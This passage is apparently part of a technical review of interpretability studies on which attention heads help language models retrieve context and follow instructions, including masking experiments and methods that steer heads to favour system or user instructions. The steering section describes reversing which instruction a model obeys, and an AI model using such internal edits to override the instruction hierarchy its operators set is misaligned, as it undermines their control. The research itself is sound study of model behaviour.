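Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM (school mathematics problems in four languages) and MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice reasoning questions in five languages).

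| Model and test | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-Transition Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |

Masking Retrieval-Transition Heads did the most damage in all four rows. Patel and colleagues do not say whether the random heads came from the same layers, so a difference in layers may explain part of the gap.

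The experiments don't show that these heads control the output language. The question and the expected answer were always in the same language, so the model never had to follow an instruction to switch languages. Masking the heads also hurt performance when everything was in English, reducing Llama's MGSM score from 73.2 to 3.6.

Patel and colleagues examined German MMLU-ProX questions that Qwen answered correctly without masking but incorrectly when either set of heads was masked. With Retrieval-Transition Heads masked, 64% of the answers broke down into nonsense, repetition or loops, compared with 13% when the ordinary retrieval heads were masked. Most of the other answers were fluent but missed information that the model needed. Answering in the wrong language was also not the typical failure here. Retrieval-Transition Heads seem necessary for writing coherently about what the model has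 retrieved, which it must do for almost any task, including obeying "reply in German".

### A request can change where a head reads

Some attention heads take part in both retrieval and instruction following. An instruction can change a retrieving head's query, and so what the head looks for. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. Each image showed a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, with a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

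The researchers took the queries of eight heads from a run with a question about a heart and inserted them into a run with a question about a star. The model then gave the letter inside the heart in 81.0% of cases. The queries of these heads therefore carried the request, while their keys represented the contents of the panels.

The model did this matching at the word "star" in the question, before it began to answer. Another 16 heads then carried the location of the panel to the position where the model writes its answer. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the text, the model gave its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads from the same layers. Other heads used the location to read the letter.

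In this task, small groups of heads carry what the prompt asks for. But the researchers did not choose these heads based on whether they copy text, and a request for one letter is much simpler than a constraint on a whole reply. The result may also not hold for text-only models.

### No direct test on constraints

The most direct test would be to mask retrieval heads and measure how often the model satisfies the constraints in IFEval or a similar benchmark. No published study appears to have done this.

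Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, came close to answering this question. Their method, RetMask, generates two responses to each user instruction, one from the normal model and one from the same model with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal model's response. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they masked 40 heads and collected about 294,000 pairs of responses. The training raised the model's average score on tasks with 128,000-token inputs from 46.4 to 48.7. When the rejected responses came from a model with 40 other heads masked instead, the score rose to only 47.0 to 47.2.

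Ma and Okazaki reported scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, but not on IFEval. The MT-Bench scores rose from 0.75 to 0.77 in Llama and from 0.86 to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B. The trained models were tested with every head active, so these scores don't measure how masking affects instruction following.

The examples of masked responses are more informative. Asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the masked model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got the address wrong. Another prompt asked the model to rate a story in a fixed format with one field, "score". The normal model used the format and gave the story 20 out of 100. With retrieval heads masked, the model produced fields that weren't in the format and gave the story 90. Ma and Okazaki present this as a failure unique to masking retrieval heads, but their control model, with other heads masked, also failed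 to use the format and answered in a sentence. The clearest difference between the two masked models was the rating, since the control gave the story 20, as the normal model did.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) measured IFEval after deleting stored keys and values for part of the prompt, which makes those tokens unavailable to every head. Some types of constraint failed much earlier than others. When the prompt contained several instructions, the model almost always obeyed constraints on the language of the reply at first, but compliance fell quickly as the researchers deleted more. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocked heads that help a model follow instructions to rely on either text or an image, and the model's IFEval score barely changed. Heads that are important for one instruction may therefore be irrelevant to most constraints.

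### Using remembered actions

The closest evidence on applying retrieved text, rather than repeating it, comes from agents, models that act in several steps. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of how a similar earlier task had been completed. They tested the agents in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. Agents scored much higher with the record than with a prompt containing one fixed example.

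| Model | Test | Fixed example | Remembered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ALFWorld | 45.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ScienceWorld | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ScienceWorld | 35.0 | 76.2 |

To find the relevant heads, Hong and colleagues collected tasks that a model failed without the record but completed with it. Using a variant of the QRHead method, they scored each head by its attention mass on the useful part of the record just before the decisive action. Masking the top ten heads in Qwen or the top five in Llama removed much of the record's benefit, while masking the same number of random heads had little effect.

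This extends the role of retrieval heads beyond answering questions, because the agent had to adapt the remembered actions to new objects and rooms. But the agent is still imitating examples, and it can copy much of their wording. Hong and colleagues also masked the heads only in agents that had the record. The same heads may help the agent read its goal or its latest observation. If so, masking them would also lower the score of an agent without a record.

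The agent also sometimes failed despite attending to the right text. In one task, it attended strongly to the remembered step for heating a mug but opened the microwave instead of using the heating command. The researchers attributed this to misleading wording in the record.

### What to expect from masking retrieval heads

The indirect evidence suggests that masking retrieval heads would make a model worse at constraints that require it to reproduce text from the prompt, such as required keywords, names or field labels. The effect on a ban on commas or a word limit is much less clear. A small effect would not show that attention heads are unimportant for these constraints, since the work on function vectors suggests that models spread instructions over many heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) similarly found that masking specialized heads affected some abilities more than others, badly damaging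 retrieval and recall of knowledge but doing less harm to mathematics and inference.

A direct test would also have to avoid damaging the model's general abilities. When Ma and Okazaki masked more than 60 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell below 10%. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking the top 10% of retrieval heads in a vision-language model made its output much more repetitive. Masking the heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered did more harm than masking them only during the answer, so a study that masked them only during the answer could underestimate their role.

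Damaged text can satisfy a constraint by accident. Suppose a model avoids commas in 15% of its replies normally and in 90% when the prompt bans them. After masking, its replies become repetitive, and it avoids commas in 50% without the ban and 85% with it. The pass rate has fallen by only 5 points, but the instruction's effect has fallen from 75 points to 35. Researchers would need to run each prompt with and without its constraint to measure this effect, and IFEval's usual score includes only the prompts with constraints.

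## Which heads matter when two instructions or sources conflict?

A model can also ignore an instruction because something else in the prompt has a stronger effect. In the price example, the old emails may contain dozens of prices, and the customer may have asked for a price directly. Researchers study such failures by building prompts that contain a conflict. They keep the content fixed, change which source or instruction the model should follow, and look for heads whose behaviour changes. A head that only processes the content should behave the same in both versions.

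### Following the text or the image

*Instruction Anchor* used 2,000 prompts in which an image and a text passage supported different answers. An instruction specified which source the model should rely on.

The researchers first blocked attention between parts of the prompt. The model still followed the instruction when its answer could not attend directly to the image or passage, but did much worse when the instruction's tokens could not. In a related test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to describe images despite misleading text. Its score for overlap with reference captions stayed at 20.0 when the researchers blocked attention from its caption to the image in three middle layers, but fell to 2.3 when they blocked attention from the instruction to the image.

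The instruction's tokens therefore seem to collect the competing answers, and the model later reads the result from those tokens. This works only if the instruction comes after the content, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. A system prompt cannot work this way because it puts the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation.

To find the heads involved, the researchers converted the residual stream at the instruction's tokens into logits and calculated a margin:

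$$M(x) = \text{logit}(\text{answer from the specified source}) - \text{logit}(\text{answer from the other source})$$

A head's score is the change in this margin when its output $o_h$ is added to the residual stream $x$ that enters its layer:

$$\text{score}(h) = M(x + o_h) - M(x)$$

If the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the head's score is 0.7. Only a few heads had high average scores, and they were in the deeper layers.

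The researchers then zeroed the outputs of the top heads at the instruction's tokens, using only prompts on which the model had followed the instruction. Zeroing the top 40 heads, about 5% of the total, reduced the rate at which the model followed the instruction from 100% to about 40%. Zeroing 40 random heads had little effect.

They also multiplied the outputs of the top 30 heads on prompts where the model had used the wrong source. The model then used the right source in up to about 60% of cases, although multiplying by 18 reduced this to almost zero. Even in the original failures, the attention layers had shifted the margin towards the specified source, while the feed-forward layers had not done so consistently. This suggests that in many failures the heads carry the right signal too weakly, which resembles what Rana found with forbidden words.

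However, a head can score high without responding to the instruction. Suppose a head always raises the margin of the passage's answer over the image's answer by 0.5. It scores 0.5 when the instruction specifies the passage and -0.5 when it specifies the image. Masking this head would make the model follow the text less often, even though its effect doesn't depend on the instruction. The top 40 heads for following text and the top 40 for following images had only five in common, so many of them may favour one source regardless of the instruction. Masking only the five shared heads had a negligible effect. Researchers could identify the heads that respond to the instruction by comparing how strongly each head favours the passage's answer under the two instructions.

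### Is there a general instruction head?

Masking the top 30 heads reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's IFEval score only from 66.4 to 65.3. Its MMLU score fell by a similar amount, from 68.3 to 66.9. These heads matter a lot for one instruction, but if they handled every instruction, masking them should also make the model break word limits and use forbidden words. The small drop in IFEval score is good evidence that they do not handle every instruction.

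This result is much weaker evidence that no general instruction heads exist. The scoring method selects heads that favour one of two known answers, so it cannot find a head that helps a model avoid commas. The researchers also masked the heads only at the instruction's tokens, so the heads stayed active while the model wrote its reply. A constraint on a long reply may depend more on that stage. Finally, they masked at most 30 heads in the IFEval test, whereas the drop of about 60 points came from masking 40.

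A pass-or-fail score can also miss a partial effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends measuring a continuous quantity that still has room to change, because masking a head may lower the model's confidence without changing the token it predicts. For a forbidden word, a researcher could measure the word's probability. The paper also warns of a common programming error. Zeroing part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix has mixed the heads together does not remove an individual head's contribution.

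### Heads that work against each other

A question can itself be misleading, for example if it asks about a dog in a picture that contains only a cat. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied such questions in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that read images and text. They kept the image fixed and paired each misleading question with a neutral one. They measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer over the true one:

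$$L = \log P(\text{false answer}) - \log P(\text{true answer})$$

They then patched each head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. A fall in $L$ meant that the head's original output had contributed to the error, and a rise meant that it had counteracted the error.

The heads that drove the error had a combined effect 1.51 times as large as that of the heads that resisted it. The driving effect was also spread across more heads, with the top five accounting for 14.0% of it on average, while the top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting effect. The constraints in a prompt may be vulnerable for the same reason, if a few heads support them while many support the competing text, but no experiment here tests this.

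Masking confirmed the two roles on 500 held-out examples. The models gave more false answers without the resisting heads and fewer without the driving heads, while masking random heads changed little. Masking the driving heads helped some models much more than others, lowering the rate of false answers from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B but only from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The driving heads also mattered when the question was wrong about an object's properties or its relation to other objects, so they seem to promote whatever the question assumes.

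*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reviews research on conflicts between a prompt and the facts a model learned in training. One study found that a small set of heads in later layers resolves these conflicts, with some favouring the prompt and others favouring memory. A later study found that the most influential of these heads do both, so they don't belong to either group.

### System instructions against user instructions

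A system prompt should normally take priority over a conflicting user request. To find heads that respond to such conflicts, *Don’t Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared each head's attention in prompts with and without a conflict. It combined several measures of the difference into one score and called the highest-scoring heads focal heads.

Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning method, FocalLoRA, trains small additions to the focal heads' query and key matrices to make these heads attend more to the system prompt. Training 0.0188% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased its compliance with system instructions by 35.5%.

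Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, used a closely related score. It combines the total change in a head's attention weights, the change in their direction as a vector, and the difference between the two sets of weights as probability distributions. For instance, if a head's weights on three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the three measures are 1.0, 0.46 and 0.63. They rescaled each measure across heads and took a weighted sum. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B.

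These scores show which heads attend differently during a conflict, but not why. A prompt with a conflict contains different words from one without, and some heads may react to those words without affecting which instruction the model obeys. The gain from FocalLoRA doesn't show that the chosen heads affected this before training, because training can teach a head to do something new. Training an equal number of random heads in the same way would show how much the choice of heads contributes to the gain.

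Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, instead measured how much the heads' output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affected the reply. Much as in Logit-Contribution Scoring, Zeng calculated how much each instruction's tokens raised the logit of the reply's first word. Summed over all heads, the system instruction's contribution was at least as large as the user instruction's in only 6.5% of prompts. When both instructions were in the user's message and one was backed by a supposed majority of professionals, the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71.0% of prompts. The system prompt's formal priority therefore had little effect on the heads' contributions.

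In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the heads separate. For each prompt, they selected the heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. In those heads, they lengthened the system instruction's value vectors and shortened the user instruction's. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5% on one set of conflicts.

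Changing the output of selected heads can reverse the outcome. But the selected heads differ from prompt to prompt, so the result doesn't identify a fixed group that enforces system instructions. Zeng and colleagues also used the method on conflicts within a user's message, making the same model favour the less authoritative of two instructions. Compliance with the more authoritative one fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

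### The pull of irrelevant text

Text that contains no instruction can still compete with one. Language models tend to give a higher probability to words that already appear in the prompt, an effect that Niu and colleagues named contextual entrainment in 2025. If the prompt includes "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to answer "France" when asked which country Tokyo is in.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences. They compared the probability of a context sentence $c$ as the reply to a question $q$, with and without that sentence in the prompt:

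$$E = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is a token of the sentence, $c_{<i}$ are the tokens before it and $|c|$ is the number of tokens. The average was 2.02 across the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Putting the sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as probable on average.

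To find the responsible heads, Liu and Chu gave each head a switch and trained the switches to make the context sentence less probable than the model's usual answer, keep predictions without the context the same, and turn off as few heads as possible. They trained a separate set of switches, called a mask, for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as the country that a city is in. They counted a head as shared if at least eight masks switched it off. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads.

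| Heads masked | Entrainment | Accuracy without context (%) | Accuracy with irrelevant context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Separate mask for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |

Masking the shared heads reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while masking the same number of random heads barely changed it (2.01). The separate masks almost eliminated entrainment, but they lowered accuracy on questions without context more than masking the shared heads did.

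The effect on actual answers was smaller. Irrelevant context lowered average accuracy by 16.8 points, and masking the shared heads recovered only 3.8. Models differed widely in how much of their loss they recovered. Masking raised the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy from 77.7% to 82.2%, almost its level without the context. The context cut the base Gemma's accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and masking raised it only to 9.3%, so other parts of the model must cause most of that failure.

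In these tests, the context never contained the correct answer, so the results don't show how masking affects questions that require the model to read the prompt. The shared heads may include retrieval heads, since both make text from the prompt more likely to appear in the reply. If so, masking them would also make useful facts harder to retrieve. Rana found that an instruction not to use a word sometimes raises that word's probability. Entrainment may also explain this, because the instruction contains the word.

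### The outcome in the residual stream

The work on heads does not settle whether a few of them determine which instruction the model follows. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, looked for the outcome in the residual stream. They tested 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) and replying in plain English. Each constraint appeared in the system prompt in some tests and in the user's message in others.

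All eight models satisfied at least 94% of the constraints when there was no conflict. With a conflict, they followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of cases, so the failures came mainly from the conflict. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, and it followed the system instruction less often than it followed the same constraint when both conflicting constraints were in the user's message.

The researchers then trained linear detectors on Llama's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The best detector predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. But a detector that used only the pair of constraints, the wording style and which constraint was in the system prompt reached 0.80. Any detector based on attention heads should have to beat a similar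 baseline, because some constraints are easier to override than others.

The signal in the residual stream that predicts which instruction will win also appears to depend on the type of constraint. In Qwen2.5-7B, detectors trained on one category, such as formatting, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.68 on their own category but only 0.50 on others.

To test whether such signals affect the outcome, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a vector to Llama's residual stream at layer 12 while it wrote. The vector was the average of the directions learned by four detectors, each for a different conflict. The share of intelligible replies that followed the system instruction rose from 0.132 to 0.530. No single detector's direction worked as well. A direction that separated the outcomes better raised the share only to 0.156, so a direction that predicts the outcome well may do little to change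 it.

This test covered one model and four conflicts, and the effect was uneven. For two of the eight combinations of conflict and role, compliance stayed near zero. The compliance check also passed some replies that should have failed. When the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense, one reply used the future tense and passed because it contained no past-tense verbs.

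Zeng's earlier attempt to steer Llama was less successful. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average internal state in conflicts involving social pressure and its average internal state in conflicts between system and user. Adding this vector seemed to strengthen instruction following whichever role gave the instruction. The evidence is weak because Zeng illustrated this with a single question under opposing word limits, and a random vector sometimes had similar effects.

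These results don't rule out a small group of decisive heads. A detector would find the outcome in the residual stream just as easily whether a few heads wrote it there or hundreds did. Steering doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either, because it adds the signal directly. To tell them apart, researchers would have to patch individual heads and check whether the signal in the residual stream and the model's choice change together.

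Testing heads one at a time may still give an incomplete answer. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that models form representations of a task immediately after processing the instruction, and that the combined effect of these representations differs from the sum of their separate effects. A head may therefore matter only when certain others are active. The paper concludes that instruction representations help select which parts of the model perform the task, and argues against assigning each component a single causal role.

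## Does attention averaged over all heads show which constraints will be ignored?

Patching every head in a model takes thousands of runs. Studies of ignored constraints often use a measurement that takes less compute, the attention a constraint receives while the model writes, averaged over many heads. If this average separated failures from successes, a detector could use it without anyone first identifying which heads carry instructions.

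Three studies have compared attention to constraints in successes and failures, and their results disagree. Li and colleagues found that attention to constraints dropped further in failures. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found more attention to constraints in failures. Rana found almost no difference. The studies also measured different things and defined failure differently.

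| Study | Attention measure | Heads averaged | Meaning of failure | Result in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average weight per constraint token | All heads | Reasoning makes the model satisfy fewer constraints | Larger drop |
| Qi and colleagues | Share of constraint tokens among the most-attended tokens | All heads in the last four layers | Wrong answer to a mathematics problem | Higher |
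| Rana | Attention to the forbidden word minus attention to "Do not" | All heads | The model writes the forbidden word | Almost the same |

### Less attention when reasoning hurts

Li and colleagues wanted to explain why asking a model to reason step by step made 13 of 14 models worse at IFEval. They used GPT-4o to find the words of each constraint in the prompt. Each model then answered twice, once directly and once after reasoning. For each token $t$ of the answer, they calculated the average attention to the constraint in each layer $l$:

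$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{tj}$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraint tokens, $H$ is the number of heads in a layer, and $A^{(l,h)}_{tj}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to constraint token $j$ just before the model writes token $t$. The drop in a layer is the difference between the averages over the two answers:

$$\Delta\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{direct}}|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{direct}}} \alpha^{(l,t)} - \frac{1}{|T_{\text{reasoned}}|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{reasoned}}} \alpha^{(l,t)}$$

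$T_{\text{direct}}$ and $T_{\text{reasoned}}$ are the tokens of the two answers, excluding the reasoning. Suppose a five-token constraint receives an average attention mass of 0.020 in the direct answer and 0.015 in the answer after reasoning. The averages per constraint token are 0.004 and 0.003, so the drop is 0.001.

Attention to the constraint dropped in most cases, and the difference between failures and successes was clearest in early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraint often rose during the answer.

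Li and colleagues describe low constraint attention as predictive of these failures, but they did not test that prediction on held-out prompts. Their attention figures come from very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the main text and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in the appendix. Reasoning reduced the share of IFEval constraints satisfied from 36% to 32% for the Qwen model and from 49% to 41% for the Llama model. Both models broke more than half of the constraints even without reasoning, so many of their failures had nothing to do with it. The largest drop was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 75% to 59%, but the attention figures do not cover that model.

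For each model in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the prompts to predict whether reasoning would help on a given prompt. This classifier does not use that model's attention. Validation accuracy was usually between 75% and 92%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often reasoning helped. Still, an attention-based detector would have to beat a classifier like this to be worth the extra work.

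The drop may be partly due to the extra text that reasoning adds before the answer, because each head divides its attention among all the preceding text. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens gives a five-token constraint an attention mass of 0.025. If the model first writes 400 tokens of reasoning, the same head gives the constraint only 0.008. This could explain why attention fell in most cases, but it explains the larger fall in failures less well, because Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well the model followed instructions.

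Reasoning can also contain a copy of the constraint. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a cover letter that ends with an exact phrase containing a telephone number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning repeated the phrase and noted that no sign-off should follow it, and the letter then ended correctly. While writing the letter, a model can attend to the copy in its reasoning instead of the original in the prompt. The measure would count that as low constraint attention, although the model is using the constraint.

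Some labels may be wrong too. Another prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku contained none, but the reasoning did, and the researchers marked the constraint as broken. Attention during the answer cannot explain a comma in the reasoning. If the attention comparison used the same scoring, some of the answers counted as failures did follow the constraint.

The type of constraint is probably a bigger problem. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval. Users can turn these models' built-in reasoning on or off without changing the parameters or the wording of the task. Turning it on lowered the share of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between passing and failing. In Qwen3-8B, 5.2% went from fail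 to pass and 6.5% from pass to fail.

Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for constraints that require counting or planning across the whole reply, but lowered it by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where a single stray character can cause a failure. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the pass rates for both groups changed in the same directions in all four models from another family, Hunyuan.

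If this also holds for the models that Li and colleagues studied, the cases where reasoning helped and the cases where it hurt contain different mixtures of constraints. Some types of constraint may receive more attention than others whether or not the model obeys them. For example, the average attention weight per token could be lower for a long constraint about paragraph structure than for a short ban on commas. The difference in attention between the two groups could then reflect the wording of the constraints. Comparing failures and successes on the same type of constraint would remove this problem.

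Much of the drop in compliance with exact-form constraints also seems to come from changes in answer length, since a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a small mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the drop shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. A model can therefore break more of these constraints without attending less to them at any given moment.

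### More attention when the task goes wrong

Qi and colleagues took problems that a model had already solved and added five properties of its correct solution, such as length, style and method, to the prompt as constraints. The model could have satisfied all five by writing the same solution again. Nevertheless, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 86.5% of the mathematics problems it had solved before, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 87.2%.

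Failure here means getting the problem wrong, whether or not the model obeys the constraints. In one example, three people own 40, 36 and 46 crabs. The constraints required at least 18 sentences, clear headings and step-by-step working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided all of these and worked out the three numbers correctly, but gave their sum as 86 instead of 122. In a separate test with only keyword constraints, models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. So most of the failures were probably wrong answers that obeyed the constraints.

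Their attention measure also differs from an average weight. For each head and each token that the model writes, they find the smallest set of earlier tokens that together receive at least half of the head's attention. They then compare the share of constraint tokens in this set with their share of the whole context:

$$c_{h,t} = \frac{|S_{h,t} \cap C| \,/\, |S_{h,t}|}{|C| \,/\, N_t}$$

$S_{h,t}$ is the set of most-attended tokens, $C$ is the set of constraint tokens, and $N_t$ is the number of tokens in the context. If constraints make up 60 of 400 tokens (15%) and three of the ten tokens in a head's set belong to constraints (30%), the score is 30% divided by 15%, or 2. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are equally common in the set and in the context.

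Qi and colleagues averaged this score over all heads in the last four layers of seven models. The average was higher in failed solutions than in correct ones at most points in the reply, and the gap widened towards the end.

A head with a higher score can have a lower attention mass on the constraints. Suppose one head gives 0.45 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, 0.03 to each of two constraint tokens and less than 0.03 to every other token. Its set contains three tokens, two of them from constraints, so its score is 4.4. A second head gives 0.55 to the first token and 0.40 to the constraints. The first token alone accounts for more than half of its attention, so its set contains no constraint tokens and its score is zero. Yet the second head may give the constraints several times as much attention as the first head does.

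The score can also rise just because the reply gets longer. Sixty constraint tokens make up 15% of a 400-token context but 7.5% of an 800-token one, so a head with the same share of constraint tokens in its set gets twice the score in the longer context. This may partly explain why scores rose during both correct and failed solutions. If failed solutions tend to be longer, it would also widen the gap between their scores and those of correct solutions.

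Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints interferes with solving the problem. But the mistake could also come first, and the model could then attend to the constraints because it spends the rest of its reply trying to meet the required length and format. Changing the attention directly would help separate these explanations, but Qi and colleagues only recorded it.

These findings do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies count different errors as failures. In one, a model fails when it concentrates on the content and forgets a ban on commas. In the other, it fails when it concentrates on the format and makes an arithmetic error. Attention to the constraint might be low in the first case and high in the second, so a monitoring system that labeled both as "failure" might find no relationship between failure and attention.

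A model can also engage closely with a constraint and still break it. Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to score how closely the reasoning text matched each constraint. The correlation between this score and success was about 0.02 for planning constraints and about -0.05 for exact-form constraints, where the reasoning in failures was, if anything, slightly more relevant. The score measures text rather than attention, but these results make it less likely that models break these constraints simply by overlooking them.

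### No useful difference for forbidden words

The forbidden-word experiment is closer to the price example, because a failure is an actual violation of the constraint. Rana calculated a Priming Index for each prompt:

$$\text{PI} = \text{TMF} - \text{NF}$$

TMF measures attention to the forbidden word where it appears in the instruction, and NF measures attention to the negation, "Do not". Both are averages over heads. In one prompt, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ___" without using the word "book". TMF was 0.30 and NF was 0.11, giving an index of 0.19, and the model answered "book". The index is based on the idea that a model may treat the instruction as a reminder of the word if it attends more to the word than to the negation.

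The first version of the paper, from January 2026, counted a failure as a priming failure if the index was positive or the instruction had raised the word's probability. By this definition, 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) were priming failures. Rana concluded that priming was the main cause and suggested monitoring attention in real time to detect violations early.

The November 2026 revision added the missing base rates. The index was positive in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, while the word's probability rose in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

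These figures are enough to calculate how well each signature would work as a yes-or-no detector. If ties count as half, its AUROC is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{share of failures flagged} - \text{share of successes flagged}}{2}$$

The attention pattern scores 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The rise in probability scores 0.572, which is better than guessing but still weak. Using the size of each measure instead of only its sign could change both results.

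Failures and successes do differ inside the model. Rana found that in failures, the feed-forward layers push more strongly toward the banned word and attention counteracts that push less. This holds across layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers, and not only in the last one. Among prompts where the word was about equally likely without the ban, the ban lowered its probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. This difference is partly true by definition, since a model is more likely to write a word that the ban has left probable.

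The heads' outputs therefore differed between failures and successes, but attention averaged over all heads did not help to tell them apart. A few heads may have attended to different tokens, with the average hiding the difference, or the heads may have attended to the same tokens but extracted different information from them. The experiment does not favour either explanation.

Attention averaged over heads was equally uninformative in a model that controls a robot. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of -0.010 between success and attention to the words that distinguish an instruction from the others for the same scene. With only 48 observations, the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.250 to 0.212, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Averaging across 720 heads could also hide an effect in particular heads.

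### How averaging can conceal a change

Suppose that ten of a model's 1,024 heads carry a constraint. Each gives it an attention mass of 0.30 when the model obeys but only 0.05 when it fails, and the other heads do not change. The average over all heads then falls by:

$$\frac{10 \times (0.30 - 0.05)}{1024} \approx 0.0024$$

Whether a detector can use such a small drop depends on how much the average varies for other reasons, such as the length of the prompt. If the values in failures and successes both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means differ by $d$, then:

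$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average over all heads has a standard deviation of 0.005, a drop of 0.0024 gives an AUROC of about 0.64. If the detector averages only the ten relevant heads, the drop is 0.25, and a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an AUROC of about 0.96. The standard deviations are invented, but they show how a failure that is easy to detect from the relevant heads can be hard to detect from the average over all heads.

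In practice, averages can be more informative than this. When Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by relevance, the average over all heads did worse than the QRHeads but clearly better than random heads. Averaging lost some of the information about facts, but far from all of it. The three studies of constraints don't include comparable figures.

Averaging over the answer's tokens can weaken the signal further. The instruction not to mention the price matters most just before the model would write the price. If the ten heads fail at only that one token of a 300-token answer, the average over the whole answer falls by about 0.000008. Averaging does less harm for a ban on commas, which applies after almost every word. A measure like that of Li and colleagues may therefore work for some constraints and not for others.

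Averaging over only some of the layers reduces dilution, but it can leave out the relevant heads. A measure restricted to the last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B would include 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. It would miss most of the heads that Wan and colleagues linked to conflicts between system and user instructions, because those were in earlier layers.

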